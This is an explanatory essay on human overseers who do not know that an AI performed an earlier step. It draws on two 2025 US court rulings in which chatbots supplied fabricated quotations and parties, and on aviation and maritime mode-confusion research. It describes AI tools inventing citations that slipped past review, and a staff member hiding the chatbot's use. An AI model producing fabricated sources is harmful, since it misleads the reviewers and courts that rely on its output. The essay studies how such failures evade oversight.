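# When human overseers do not know that an AI performed an earlier step

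## What it means for an overseer not to know that an AI acted

A court ruling, a medical report or a piece of software usually goes through several steps before someone approves it, and AI systems now perform some of those steps. An overseer is someone responsible for reviewing, approving, monitoring or stopping work, whether or not they know who or what produced it. Sometimes an overseer does not know that an AI was involved. For example, a junior colleague may paste in text from a chatbot without saying so. The overseer then checks the work as if a person had done all of it, which matters because people and AI systems tend to make different mistakes. Aviation researchers have long studied a related problem, in which an aircraft's automation changes its behaviour and the crew carries on as if it had not. Two American court cases from 2025 provide examples of the problem in office work.

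### Two withdrawn rulings

On 30 June 2025 Julien Neals, a federal district judge in New Jersey, issued an opinion refusing to dismiss a shareholder lawsuit against the drug company CorMedix. On 22 July a lawyer for CorMedix wrote to the court about a series of errors in the opinion. According to ABA Journal's *Federal judge withdraws opinion after lawyer points out fake quotes*, it misstated the outcomes of earlier cases and attributed invented quotations to court opinions and to the defendants. Neals withdrew the opinion on 23 July, and Law360 reported that he filed a corrected version on 19 August.

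The explanation came in October, after Charles Grassley, chairman of the Senate Judiciary Committee, asked what part AI had played. In a letter to the office that administers the federal courts, Neals (2025) wrote that a law school intern had used ChatGPT for legal research "without authorization, without disclosure", and against the policy of his chambers. He had only communicated that policy orally, and has since put it in writing.

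The intern's undisclosed use of ChatGPT was only part of what went wrong. Neals normally puts every draft through several levels of review, including cite-checking software, before it goes on the docket, the court's official file for the case. The June opinion was an early draft that had skipped this process. If the intern had told everyone about ChatGPT but someone had still docketed the wrong draft, the errors would have gone out anyway. Review would probably have caught the fabrications even if the intern had said nothing, because a careful cite check compares quotations with their originals. The case is therefore weak evidence that disclosure alone would have prevented the harm. It is better evidence that an AI can do part of the research for a ruling without the responsible judge's knowledge, even in chambers that forbid using AI.

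Three weeks after the CorMedix opinion, Henry Wingate, a federal judge in Mississippi, temporarily blocked a state law that restricts diversity programmes in public schools and colleges. Robinson (2026) reports in *5th Circuit reassigns Mississippi DEI case after judge’s orders cite fabricated parties* that Wingate's order named 11 plaintiffs who were never parties to the case, quoted four phrases that are not in the statute, and cited declarations from four people who do not appear in the record. Wingate (2025) explained that a law clerk had used Perplexity, an AI tool, "strictly as a foundational drafting assistant" to synthesise public information on the docket. He too said that an early draft had reached the docket without the usual review, and he called the root cause "a lapse in human oversight".

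The two letters are very similar, and both describe a skipped review, but only Neals described an intern who broke a ban and told no one. Wingate mentioned neither a ban nor concealment. He also did not say whether he had known about Perplexity before the errors came to light, so his case may not be an example of a judge who was unaware of AI use.

It is much clearer that the other people in the case did not know about the AI. On 1 August 2025 Wingate denied a request to explain the inaccuracies and attributed them to "clerical errors", according to ABA Journal's *'No further explanation is warranted' for TRO opinion with made-up allegations, parties*. The parties did not learn about Perplexity until October. By then Wingate had replaced the order with a corrected version, which still cited an appeals court decision that does not exist. In October 2026 a federal appeals court vacated the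 longer-lasting injunction he later issued and directed that another judge take over the case.

### What exactly the overseer does not know

By his own account, Neals did not know the most basic fact, that an AI had acted at all. An overseer who knows this can still lack other facts.

An overseer may know that an AI was involved without knowing its role or the authority under which it acted. "The clerk used AI" could mean that a tool found the cases, summarised the file or wrote the paragraphs, and each of these calls for a different check. In Mississippi, Perplexity was used to summarise the docket, and many of the errors concerned things a docket contains, such as the parties and the declarations. A reviewer who knew this could have started by comparing every name with the file, while one who knew only that "AI" had helped might have spent the time on the legal citations. Authority can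 vary even within one office. Neals banned generative AI for research and drafting, but he noted that his approved cite-checking tool also contains AI, and he instructs his clerks to verify its work. He therefore knows that the tool contains AI, what it does, who allowed it and who checks it.

Finally, an overseer may not know whether a person has checked what the AI produced. This can happen even when no AI took part, since an unreviewed draft by a human clerk looks much like a reviewed one. Hearing that somebody has been through the text doesn't establish that all of it was checked. A person had plainly given the corrected Mississippi order some attention, because the wrong plaintiffs were gone, but it still cited a nonexistent case. A reader who took "corrected" to mean "checked throughout" would have relied on that case.

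These gaps can remain even after overseers learn that an AI took part. *Federal appeals court takes state DEI case away from Judge Henry Wingate* (Arrington, 2026) quotes the appeals opinion's complaint that the district court, "or perhaps, being charitable, its AI agent", had manipulated the governing law. The phrase is sarcastic, but it reflects a real difficulty, because Wingate's account of a docket summary does not establish who or what produced the legal reasoning.

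Not knowing that an AI performed a step is different from trusting an AI too much. A judge who knows that ChatGPT did the research, and signs because he thinks ChatGPT is usually right, understands how the step was done but overestimates its reliability. A judge who does not know about ChatGPT is trusting the intern. Both sign an unchecked draft, but the remedies differ. Warnings about chatbots help only a judge who knows where a chatbot was used, and disclosing that use does little for a judge who already knew and signed anyway. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley Releases Judges’ Responses Owning Up to AI Use* quotes Grassley's warning, made when he released the two letters, against "laziness, apathy or overreliance on artificial assistance". Overreliance is a poor description of what Neals reported, because as far as he knew, nobody was using AI.

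His ban may even have made the problem worse, because a judge who has forbidden AI has reason to assume that drafts contain none. Allison Goddard, a magistrate judge in California who trains other judges on AI, told Bloomberg Government's *Judges' AI Blunders Spark Debate on Technology Use in Courts* (2025) that students now come from a generation that "learned how to write using generative AI" and may think it acceptable in chambers. Xavier Rodriguez, a federal judge in Texas, encourages his staff to use AI but requires them to clear each new tool with him and to check its output in a legal database. From these rules alone, he would know which tools his staff use but not which paragraphs of a given draft came from one.

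### The basic terms

The terms for describing such cases come partly from aviation and partly from the study of documents and data. The examples below apply them to the CorMedix opinion. The examples for "mental model" and "mode error" describe what a judge in Neals's position might think or do, since Neals did not describe how he read the draft.

| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Pipeline | A sequence of steps, done by people or AI systems, in which each step uses the output of the one before | Research, then a draft opinion, then publication on the docket |
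| Upstream step | A step completed before the work reaches the overseer in question | The ChatGPT research, from the judge's position |
| Step state | Who or what performed a step, under whose authority, and who or what has checked it | ChatGPT did research, against chambers policy, and the draft skipped the standard review |
| Provenance | The history of a piece of work: who or what made and changed it, from which sources, and with what checks | The route from a chatbot's answer, through an unreviewed draft, to a published ruling |
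| Provenance record | Stored data about the steps behind a piece of work | The docket entry stating that the court had entered the opinion in error |
| Disclosure | Telling a person that an AI was involved | The word to the judge that the intern never gave |
| Mental model | A person's working picture of how a system behaves and how it is likely to fail | "An intern may misread a case but will not make one up" |
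| Mode | A configuration in which the same input or output means something different from what it means in another | With human research, a quotation is copied text; with chatbot research, it may be invented |
| Mode confusion | A mismatch between the mode a system is in and the mode its operator believes it is in | The judge believes that people did all the research |
| Mode error | An action that would be right in the assumed mode and is wrong in the actual one | Checking an argument's logic and taking its quotations as given |
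| Automation surprise | An event in which automation does something its operator did not expect | Opposing counsel points out quotations that nobody wrote or spoke |

"Mode" is the odd word in this list, because a judge's chambers has no switch or dial. The simplest example of a mode is caps lock. When it is on, the same key produces a different letter, so a typist who hasn't noticed will enter a password wrongly while pressing all the right keys. In chambers, a quotation followed by a case name looks the same on the page whether an intern copied it from the cited opinion or a language model generated it.

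### Situation awareness in a judge's chambers

Situation awareness means, roughly, knowing what is going on well enough to act. The human-factors researcher Mica Endsley defined it in 1988 as having three levels: perceiving the relevant facts, comprehending what they mean, and projecting what will happen next. The National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022), a review of research on people who work alongside AI, cites 47 studies in which situation awareness predicted performance, a count that excludes any studies that found no link.

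For a judge reviewing the CorMedix draft, perception would have meant knowing that ChatGPT had supplied research, which passages relied on it, and that nobody had yet run the cite check. Comprehension would have meant understanding that chatbots can invent fluent quotations, so a tidy citation no longer shows that somebody has read the case. A judge who thought of ChatGPT as a kind of search engine could know about the research and still miss this. Projection would have meant foreseeing that if the draft were docketed as it stood, the lawsuit would go forward on faulty reasoning, the losing side would look up the citations, and other litigants might rely on the opinion. Neals gave that last concern as a reason for removing the opinion from public view.

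Each level depends on the one below it. A judge may understand how chatbots fail but have no reason to look for those failures in a draft that looks like an intern's work.

Endsley also defined situation awareness for teams, which requires every member to have the awareness that their own responsibilities demand. One member knowing a fact does not help if the person who needs it doesn't know it. The chambers failed this test as a team because the intern knew about ChatGPT but the judge, who had to answer for the opinion, did not.

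The National Academies committee also distinguished a mental model, which is built up over years and fairly stable, from awareness of the current situation, which needs constant updating. This distinction explains why this failure is becoming easier to make. Who does which task used to belong to the mental model. A judge could learn once that interns do research by reading cases, and that would remain true. When tasks move back and forth between people and AI systems, the committee argued, people have to track who is doing what as part of their awareness of the current situation. A judge would need to update that knowledge with every draft, and perhaps with every paragraph.

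Some safety researchers distrust the concept of situation awareness. Sidney Dekker has argued that people construct it after the event, a view that Manheim and Homewood (2025) reject in *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*. Dekker's objection has some force in the CorMedix case, because it was easy in October to list what a judge should have known in June. But one item on that list does not depend on hindsight, because the intern knew in June where the research had come from and did not pass that information on. Researchers can also measure people's awareness while they work, which makes the concept less dependent on reconstruction.

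### Oversight after the fact and live control

Manheim and Homewood use "control" for measures that act before or during a system's operation to prevent failures. They use "oversight" for measures that mostly come afterwards or at the level of policy, and that detect failures, correct them or deter future ones. They accept that the distinction depends on where one draws the boundary of the system. An inspector who rejects faulty goods at the end of an assembly line can be seen as overseeing the line, or as the control component of a larger system that includes both. The review in a judge's chambers can also be seen either way, because it looks back at the drafting but can still prevent publication. When the two drafts were published without that review, the courts lost their last point of control. The lawyers' complaints, the senator's questions and the appeal that followed were all oversight.

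Many AI pipelines place the human at this late point, which is a weaker position than a pilot's. A pilot who notices the wrong mode can take over while the aircraft is still flying, and has instruments that show the current mode. The reviewer of a finished document can accept it, reject it or send it back, but the research is already over. Any sign of how the research was done has to be in the document or come with it.

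Manheim and Homewood consider the ability to detect failures the fundamental requirement of oversight, and they say it depends on understanding the system's inputs, its components and how they interact. An overseer who does not know about an AI step is wrong about the components, but may still detect failures. The lawyers in New Jersey and Mississippi found serious errors within weeks or days, months before either judge acknowledged any use of AI, because they knew their cases thoroughly and had good reason to read closely. Most reviewers know less about the material and have less at stake. Even in Mississippi, it was journalists who publicly questioned the nonexistent case in the corrected order, according to a report carried by News From The States.

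An error still has to be undone after someone finds it. The CorMedix opinion stood for 23 days. In Mississippi, 15 months passed between the first order and the appeals court's decision, which also faulted Wingate's reading of Supreme Court precedent. By then he had removed the original order from public view. The appeals judges had a copy because the state's lawyers had attached one to a later motion, and Robinson reported that the court called itself "lucky".

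## What studies of pilots and ships found about mode confusion

Researchers first described mode errors in simple office machines such as word processors. The user sets the mode, and nothing happens until the user presses a key. The wrong result usually appears on the screen at once, so the mistake is easy to notice and undo.

Sarter and Woods (1993), in *Cognitive Engineering in Aerospace Application*, argued that this account no longer covered the problems in airliners. Pilots had moved from flying by hand to supervisory control, in which a person gives instructions to automation and watches it carry them out. The central automation was the flight management system, a computer that could follow a programmed route from take-off to landing. Pilots typed the route, speeds and altitudes into a keyboard unit or dialed single values into a separate panel. They also selected the mode on that panel.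 They had at least five ways to change altitude. Abbreviations on the instrument in front of each pilot showed which modes were active.

### How a supervisor loses track of the mode

Unlike a word processor, the flight management system can change mode without a command. Suppose a pilot selects "vertical speed" mode and sets a rate of climb. If the climb is so steep that the airspeed leaves its permitted range, the system switches to "level change" mode, which keeps the speed safe. The rate of climb can then change sharply even though nobody has touched the controls. The system also changes mode when the aircraft reaches a target, such as the altitude at which it should level off.

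Modes also interact, sometimes in ways that pilots do not expect. In 1990 an Airbus A320 crashed short of the runway at Bangalore after its pilot had put it into a mode called "open descent", apparently without realising. In this mode the engines go to idle and the system ignores any altitude limits the crew programmed earlier. One of the three ways to enter it was to select a lower altitude while the aircraft was within 200 feet of its previous target altitude. Sarter and Woods infer that the pilot did not know how close he was to the old target, expected no mode change and so may not have looked for one. The crew discovered the problem ten seconds before impact. Engineers have since developed formal methods of searching a design for such unexpected mode changes.

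Feedback about the modes was weak. Each display showed only part of the information pilots needed, so they had to combine several to work out what the aircraft would do next. A value a pilot entered during cruise might have no visible effect until descent. One pilot could also make an entry that the other did not notice, and that entry might change the effect of the next one.

As a result, a pilot supervising the automation could now make a serious mistake just by failing to intervene, whereas a typist has to press a key to commit a mode error. Someone who reviews finished work is in much the same position as the pilot, since the usual mistake is to let something through.

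### What airline pilots reported

Sarter and Woods sent a questionnaire to 887 pilots who flew the Boeing 737-300 for one airline. The 135 who replied had an average of 944 hours on that aircraft. The questionnaire built on Earl Wiener's earlier survey of Boeing 757 pilots. Among those with more than a year on the 757, about 55 per cent agreed that its automation still surprised them, and about 20 per cent agreed that it had modes and features they did not understand. The 737 pilots gave broadly similar ratings. Sarter and Woods also asked them to describe in detail surprises they had experienced.

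Data entry accounted for 54 reports. Three slightly different versions of the software were in use, so an entry that worked on one aircraft could fail on another. The "Invalid Entry" message did not help pilots find the right format.

Another 38 reports concerned the logic of vertical navigation, the mode that flies a programmed climb or descent. One crew had levelled off at 29,000 feet as air traffic control instructed, but had left 31,000 feet in the computer as their cruising altitude. The aircraft flew past the point where it should have started down, and its speed fell from 280 to 190 knots. When the pilots started the descent themselves, the aircraft descended at 6,000 feet a minute to regain its planned path.

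A further 28 reports described mode changes that the pilots had not commanded, most often the switch from vertical speed to level change.

The survey was meant to collect kinds of problem. It cannot show how often surprises happen, because only 15 per cent of the pilots replied, and those who had been surprised may have been more likely to reply. Sarter and Woods saw the same kinds of problem when they watched ten crews learning to fly the 737-300. The trainees soon mastered routine tasks, but many could not apply what they knew to an unusual situation. For example, a pilot might correctly describe what the automatic throttle does in a normal take-off but be unable to work out what it would do in an aborted one.

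Woods and Sarter (1998) concluded in *Learning from Automation Surprises and "Going Sour" Accidents* that surprises are most likely when three conditions coincide: the automation acts without an immediately preceding instruction, the user's mental model has gaps, and feedback is weak. An AI step that nobody mentions to the overseer can meet all three. They also found that crews usually noticed a misunderstanding because the aircraft did something unexpected, and seldom because of what they read on a display. Someone reviewing a document that contains an invented quotation may get no such warning, because the document doesn't do anything.

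### Twenty pilots in a simulator

Sarter and Woods then built the reported problems into a simulated flight from Los Angeles to San Francisco. Twenty pilots flew it one at a time, for about an hour each. Fourteen had flown the 737-300 for an airline, and six were finishing their training on it. An instructor acted as the second pilot and as air traffic control. An observer sat behind them, recorded what they did and introduced failures. During quiet periods, the pilots answered questions about what the system was doing and what it would do next.

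Fewer than six pilots had difficulty with any of the main routine tasks, such as changing the route or setting up a holding pattern, but most pilots struggled with the tasks and questions below.

| Task or question | Result |
|---|---|
| Describe how to abort a take-off at 40 knots with the automatic throttle on | 16 of 20 did not mention disconnecting the automatic throttle |
| Predict the two main mode indications during take-off | 5 predicted both, 12 predicted one, 3 predicted neither |
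| Say when the mode for abandoning a landing becomes available | 5 knew the altitude, 8 knew only that it depended on altitude, 7 did not know |
| Say how to cancel approach mode once the aircraft is following the landing signals | 3 knew all three ways, 3 knew two, 7 mixed working and useless methods, 7 knew none |
| Explain how the system controls speed in two types of automatic descent | 9 were right about one type, 8 about the other |
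| Say where each type of automatic descent ends | 12 were right about one type, 9 about the other |
| Explain what happens if the glideslope signal, which guides the descent to the runway, fails | 54 per cent were right for a failure at about 3,000 feet, 15 per cent for one below 1,500 feet |

The percentages in the last row could fit a group of 13 pilots but not all 20, so some pilots may have missed those questions.

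The aborted take-off shows how a familiar action can become a mode error. A pilot who wants to stop pulls the throttles back. But below 64 knots the automatic throttle is still driving them towards take-off power, so they will move forward again unless the pilot disconnects the automatic throttle. Thirteen pilots did not understand this. Another three knew how the automatic throttle worked but did not apply that knowledge until they were prompted. Four gave the right answer immediately, but one of them thought disconnecting was simply standard procedure and did not know what it was for.

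Sarter and Woods also switched off the glideslope signal during the final descent. The simulator indicated the failure mainly by removing symbols from the display. Some pilots took several minutes to notice, though they were not timed precisely, even while looking straight at the display. Sarter and Woods concluded that removing a symbol is a poor way to signal a problem. An overseer who has to infer AI use from the absence of a colleague's usual notes or drafts faces a similar task.

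Experience helped with some of these problems. Five of the six trainees forgot at least once to activate a mode that would reach a new target they had entered, compared with two of the 14 experienced pilots. None of the trainees could say what happens when a pilot asks for too steep a climb in vertical speed mode, and neither could five of the experienced pilots. Several participants had been unaware of these gaps, including one who said afterwards, "I never knew that I did not know this."

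The study was limited to one aircraft type and a small group of volunteers. It had no comparison group with better displays or more training, so it cannot separate the effects of display design and training. Many of the results also come from what pilots said in answer to questions. The pilots described an aborted take-off but did not perform one, and two said they would hold the throttles back by hand. With a hand on the throttles, more of them might have felt the problem and reacted, although Sarter and Woods doubted it. The study is better evidence that experienced pilots misunderstood their automation than of how often those misunderstandings would have caused an accident.

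### The grounding of the Royal Majesty

On 9 June 1995 the cruise ship Royal Majesty left St George's, Bermuda, for Boston with 1,509 people aboard. At 22:25 the next day it ran aground on a shoal about 10 miles east of Nantucket, about 17 miles from where its officers thought it was. Nobody was hurt, but the damage and lost revenue came to about $7 million. The US National Transportation Safety Board traced the error to the cable of the ship's GPS antenna (*Grounding of the Panamanian Passenger Ship Royal Majesty*, 1997).

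About 52 minutes after departure, the cable had separated from its connector enough to interrupt the satellite data, and some 20 minutes later the data stopped permanently. The receiver switched to dead reckoning, which estimates a ship's position from its last known position, heading and speed. Dead reckoning did not correct for the wind and current, which slowly pushed the ship west. By the clock times in the investigation, more than 33 hours passed between the first interruption and the grounding, though the NTSB elsewhere says more than 34.

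The receiver signaled the change with a one-second chirp, then showed the letters "SOL" and "DR" in small characters for the rest of the voyage. But it stood in the chart room, behind the console where the officer on watch normally sat, and the installer had not connected its external alarm switch to anything.

The autopilot did not detect the change of mode either. The receiver sent its positions in a standard format that includes a code for the type of device. Raytheon, which made the receiver, used the GPS code in both modes because the standard's list of operating modes did not include dead reckoning. When satellite data were missing, the receiver sent a separate marker with its positions, flagging them as invalid. STN Atlas, which made the autopilot, had not programmed it to read that marker because its designers expected a GPS receiver without satellite data to send blanks.

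A backup alarm also failed to sound. The autopilot made its own dead-reckoning estimate of the ship's position and triggered an alarm if the GPS receiver's position differed from it by more than 200 metres. Once the receiver was also using dead reckoning, both calculations relied on the same compass and speed readings, so they continued to agree as the ship drifted away from the position they gave. The officers plotted the ship's position on a paper chart every hour, but this was not an independent check because they took the coordinates from the GPS receiver.

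All the watch officers testified that they had not seen "SOL" or "DR" during the voyage, although they knew what the letters meant. They had seen them during earlier spells of poor reception, which usually lasted a few minutes, made the map on the radar screen jump about and set off the position alarm. They may have learned from this to expect bad GPS data to look erratic. On this voyage the map was steady, which would have been a good sign in satellite mode. The NTSB also found that most of the officers did not know enough about the receiver's ability to switch to dead reckoning. Although they recognised the abbreviations, they evidently did not know what the autopilot would do with the positions that followed.

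The officers had several chances to find the error from the ship's surroundings. In the early evening the chief officer took a radar target for the buoy at the entrance to the Boston traffic lanes. It was probably a different buoy, about 15 miles from the right one, but it appeared about when and where he expected. Glare from the setting sun kept him from checking by eye, and he thought the GPS made that unnecessary. Later, lookouts reported red lights not normally visible from the traffic lanes, and then blue and white water ahead. The second officer acknowledged the reports but did nothing. He also told the master that he had seen the next buoy when he had not. He later explained that he had "checked the GPS and was on track".

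The officers could have checked the ship's position independently with Loran-C, a navigation system that uses radio stations on land. After the grounding, it showed the correct position. The chief officer testified that he had compared the two systems twice that afternoon and found them about a mile apart. The NTSB nevertheless concluded that the officers had not been deliberately cross-checking them. It listed the probable causes as the officers' overreliance on automation, the cruise line's failure to train them adequately, faults in the design of the bridge system and its procedures, and the second officer's failure to act on the cues.

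### The Boeing 737 MAX

The officers of the Royal Majesty knew that they had a GPS receiver and an autopilot, but the pilots of Lion Air Flight 610 had not been told that their Boeing 737 MAX had the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). MCAS automatically pushed the aircraft's nose down when a sensor indicated that the nose was too high relative to the oncoming air.

The flight crashed into the Java Sea about 13 minutes after leaving Jakarta on 29 October 2018, killing all 189 people on board, according to *Accredited representative to NTSC investigation of collision with terrain*, a notice from Australia's transport safety investigators, the ATSB. PBS's *Inadequate training contributed to Boeing crash in Indonesia, report finds* quotes a statement by Soerjanto Tjahjono, the head of the Indonesian investigation, that MCAS relied on a single sensor, which gave false readings,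 and that the aircraft's manual and the crew's training "did not include information about MCAS". The investigators considered MCAS's design and certification inadequate.

A summary of *Final Report B38M (PK-LQP) en route northeast of Jakarta Indonesia* (2019), by the Indonesian committee KNKT, calls MCAS "undisclosed", which means the Lion Air crew did not know about the function. The summary also describes similar trouble on the aircraft's previous flight. The defect entry made after that flight was incomplete, and nobody corrected the fault before the aircraft flew again.

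Nobody had told the pilots about MCAS, but that alone does not explain the crash. The investigators listed nine contributing factors, and one investigator, Nurcahyo Utomo, says in Cranfield University's *Lion Air Flight 610* that all nine had to happen together. The factors included weaknesses in the crew's manual flying and communication that had already shown up in training.

Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302, another 737 MAX, crashed on 10 March 2019. Malaysiakini reports that all 157 people on board died. This crash is a poorer example of a crew who did not know that a function existed, because the statement about the missing information concerned the Lion Air crew, and the existence of MCAS was public knowledge by March.

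### Which accident is closer to an undisclosed AI step

Lion Air is closer to the CorMedix case in what the overseer did not know. Neals, the CorMedix judge, was unaware of the tool itself, not just of its state. He had no mode display to monitor and no reason to want one, so better monitoring would not have helped him. But while the pilots had no information about MCAS, Neals knew about generative AI and had forbidden it, so he could at least have asked the intern whether any had gone into the draft.

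The Royal Majesty is a better example of how such an error reaches the overseer. The Lion Air pilots soon knew that something was wrong, even if they did not know the cause, because MCAS moved the aircraft. The ship's officers received coordinates that looked just like the usual ones. Similarly, a fabricated quotation looks like a real one to the judge who reads it. Checks can also fail as they did on the ship. A reviewer who compares an AI-written summary with notes from the same AI may find that they agree perfectly, but this does not show that either is true.

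The ship is also the closer match when an overseer knows that an office uses AI but not whether it produced the item at hand. An editor whose staff sometimes draft with a chatbot knows about the automation but not its current state. A general announcement that the office uses AI would have helped someone in Neals's position, but this editor already knows this and needs to know whether the chatbot was used for each draft.

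### Whether "mode confusion" blames the operator

One objection to the term "mode confusion" is that it describes a state of mind, which encourages people to look for the fault in whoever was confused. The NTSB gives the 1992 crash of an Air Inter Airbus A320 near Strasbourg as an example of mode confusion. The pilots had meant to descend at an angle of 3.3 degrees and instead entered a descent of 3,300 feet a minute. The NTSB also noted that the two settings looked almost identical on the display, which makes the error look less like carelessness. Sarter and Woods had criticised a display with the same flaw, on which pilots had to check a separate mode indication to know what a number meant.

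Woods and Sarter described problems with cockpit automation as breakdowns in coordination between people and machines, which designers, trainers and operators all influence. Others in the industry blamed crews. Designers' typical responses, which Woods and Sarter collected, were that the system had "performed as designed" or that the people using it had behaved erratically. Accident analyses found that human performance contributed to about 70 to 75 per cent of aviation mishaps, and some readers concluded that the remedy was to remove the human or prescribe every action. Woods and Sarter rejected that conclusion, as well as the opposite complaint that aircraft simply had too much automation.

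Their reply is persuasive about mode errors. These errors can only happen on a machine that gives the same action different meanings, so the user's confusion is never the whole explanation. The simulator study also supports their reply. Because 16 of 20 pilots left out the same step, the individual pilots are unlikely to be the main problem.

Mode confusion does not excuse everything a crew does. The Royal Majesty's second officer told the master that he had seen a buoy when he had not, and the NTSB found that this denied the master a chance to investigate. The officer's misplaced trust in the GPS helps explain why he thought the ship was safe, but he still chose to give a false report. Likewise, a better form or display might discourage an intern from concealing the use of a chatbot, but the lack of one does not excuse the concealment.

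The NTSB's recommendations covered both the crew and the equipment. It told the cruise line to train its officers and require them to use more than one source of position. It asked Raytheon for alarms that continue until someone silences them, and STN Atlas for bridge systems that compare several independent receivers. It also wanted the organisations that write the data standards to add an explicit way to mark positions that came from dead reckoning.

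## The hidden AI step modelled as a mode, with a worked example

Sarter and Woods found gaps in pilots' knowledge by questioning them and watching them fly. Other researchers look for such gaps by writing down how a machine behaves and how its user thinks it behaves, then having a computer search for situations in which the two disagree. They developed the method mainly for autopilots, but it also suits a draft that either a person or an AI may have written.

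### Comparing a machine with its user's picture of it

The basic tool is the state machine, a list of the states a system can be in and the events that move it from one to another. A lamp with a push-button has two states and one event. In *Using model checking to help discover mode confusions and other automation surprises*, Rushby (2002) proposed describing both the automation and the operator's mental model as state machines and running them side by side. A program called a model checker tries every possible sequence of events and prints the steps that lead to any mismatch. Test pilots in a simulator can try only a small fraction of those sequences, but they behave more like real pilots than a simple model does.

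Rushby's example came from a NASA study in which 22 airline crews flew simulated missions. One crew, in an MD-88, had clearance to climb to 5,000 feet. When the captain dialled in that altitude, the autopilot armed a "capture" function that would stop the climb there. As the aircraft approached the target, the autopilot switched to a levelling-off mode and disarmed the capture function. A tenth of a second later, the captain adjusted the rate of climb. This cancelled the levelling-off mode, so nothing remained to stop the climb. "Oops, it didn't arm," he said as the aircraft passed 5,000 feet. The aircraft levelled off at about 5,500 feet. The only sign that the autopilot was in this vulnerable state was that a window on the display had gone blank.

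Rushby described the autopilot with two variables: its current climb mode, and whether the capture function was armed. The pilot's mental model needed only one, which was whether the aircraft would stop at the target altitude. The two descriptions agree as long as the following holds:

*pilot expects the aircraft to stop at the target = capture is armed OR levelling-off mode is active*

The checker took 0.24 seconds to find a sequence that broke this rule, essentially the same one as the captain's. Rushby then tried a repair that two other researchers had suggested. The checker found that the repair created a new surprise, and when he fixed that, the checker found another. He did not know whether his description matched the real MD-88 autopilot, so these results apply only to his simplified design.

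He also modelled a forgetful pilot, whose belief about the capture function could flip at any moment. The design still produced no surprises if a light showed whether the function was armed and the pilot looked at it before every action. Her belief could be wrong between actions, as long as it was right when she acted. By the same logic, when a reviewer decides how to check a draft, they need to know who wrote it.

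### Error, blocking and augmenting states

A mental model can safely leave things out. The MD-88 pilot would not need to know that the levelling-off mode existed if ignoring it never led to a wrong prediction. In *On abstractions and simplifications in the design of human-automation interfaces*, Heymann and Degani worked out which details a user can safely ignore. They start from four descriptions: the machine, the user's task, the interface, and the "user model", which is what manuals and training tell the user about the machine. The task description lists the groups of states the user must tell apart.

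Their main example is a vehicle transmission with eight internal states, grouped into low, medium and high speed. The driver pushes a lever to shift up, which moves the transmission to medium from two of the three low states but straight to high from the third. If the display shows only "low", the driver can't predict which speed the lever will select.

To test a design, Heymann and Degani pair each state of the machine with the state the user model would indicate at the same time. They look for two kinds of faulty pair, error states and blocking states. *Safety-Relevant Mode Confusions* (Bredereke and Lankenau, 2004) lists a third kind from Degani and Heymann's work, the augmenting state. All three have counterparts in the review of a draft.

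| Fault | Meaning | What it could look like in draft review |
|---|---|---|
| Error state | The user model indicates a different mode from the one the machine is in | A chatbot wrote the draft, and the reviewer thinks a colleague did |
| Blocking state | The machine can make a visible change that the user model does not include | A database has no record of a cited case. The reviewer, who has allowed only for misquoted cases, assumes a typing mistake |
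| Augmenting state | The user model includes a change that the machine cannot make | The reviewer expects the author to be able to explain what a source said, but nobody has read it |

The draft enters an error state when its writer opens the chatbot, because the reviewer does not see this happen. Pizziol, Tessier and Dehais, in *What the heck is it doing?*, call such an event a "hidden transition". In one of their examples, a drone test in July 2011, the drone was flying itself to its first waypoint when rain began and a safety pilot took over by hand. While trying to land, he accidentally flew over the waypoint. The drone's software registered this and moved on to the next phase of the mission, but the operators' procedure did not, because the drone was under manual control. When the rain stopped and the pilot handed control back, the drone headed for the second waypoint. Its operators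 expected it to resume its course to the first, so they took this for a failure and began to panic.

Pizziol and colleagues suggest that the designer can either remove one party's right to make the change alone or have the system inform the other party. In an office, a writer would need the reviewer's agreement before using AI, or the system would label the draft to show that AI was used. They warn that informing the other party is less certain to work when that party is human, because a person can miss or misread the message.

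Understanding the machine better does not replace that message. *Do You Know What Mode You're In?* (Andre and Degani, 1997) describes how Degani set his car's cruise control to 40 miles per hour on a rainy night. When the traffic sped up, he pressed the accelerator and drove at 60 for about ten miles, and he forgot that the cruise control was set. He took his foot off the pedal on an exit ramp. When the car slowed to just below 40, the cruise control took over again with a jolt, and he lost control of the car at an empty junction. The controls looked the same whether the cruise control was waiting to resume or had never been set, so a driver who understood the system but did not remember setting it could not have predicted what it would do. A reviewer who understands an AI system but receives its draft unlabelled is in the same position.

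Such designs can be common within a single system. *Finding Safety-Critical Causes of Mode Confusion Using Model Checking* (Byrnes and Sturton, 2019) reports 52 transitions with at least one point where the system failed to communicate its internal state to the driver.

However, the user does not need to see every difference. Heymann and Degani call two states "compatible" if they belong to the same group and any sequence of later events leads from both to the same groups. A display can show compatible states as one. In the transmission example, this reduces eight states to five. The three low states have to stay separate, but the two medium states can merge, and so can the three high ones. For a reviewer choosing a check, human and AI drafts are compatible if the same check is best for both. In that case, the reviewer does not need a label that separates them.

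### The formal definition of mode confusion

Bredereke and Lankenau complained that researchers had studied mode confusion for years without defining it rigorously. Their own definition compares what the user perceives with what the user expects. Let *R* be the machine's real behaviour, limited to what matters for safety, and *M* the user's mental model of it. Let *S(R)* be the part of the real behaviour that reaches the user's mind through the senses, and *S′(M)* what the user expects to perceive. Then:

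*mode confusion occurs if and only if S(R) is not a refinement of S′(M)*

"Refinement" means that the machine does nothing the user's model rules out and always does what the model treats as certain. A failure of refinement in any detail of the behaviour is an automation surprise, and it is called mode confusion when that detail is safety-relevant.

Under this definition, people who are aware of their uncertainty are not confused. Someone who dials a number expects either a ringing tone or a busy tone, so neither is a surprise. A reviewer who thinks "a chatbot may have written this" is likewise uncertain but not confused. But the reviewer must keep both possibilities in mind, and Bredereke and Lankenau note that tracking several alternatives can quickly exceed what a person can manage.

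They sort mode confusions by cause. The user may have wrong knowledge of the system, misjudge which parts of it matter for safety, fail to observe an event, or lose track of a mental model that was correct. An undisclosed AI step mainly causes a failure of observation. A judge who knew that ChatGPT was used for the research but thought it was a search engine would instead have wrong knowledge of the system.

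The definition has a serious gap when applied to reviewing drafts, because it separates what can happen from what cannot but ignores how likely anything is. A reviewer who believes that people never invent sources is confused, in the strict sense, when a chatbot has written the draft. A reviewer who accepts that people very occasionally invent sources is not confused, because that reviewer's model allows for them, but may still check for them far too seldom. A change of mode in an autopilot changes what the aircraft will do, while a change of author usually changes only how likely each kind of error is. We therefore need to count errors to see how much a wrong belief harms a reviewer's work.

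### A worked example: one check per draft

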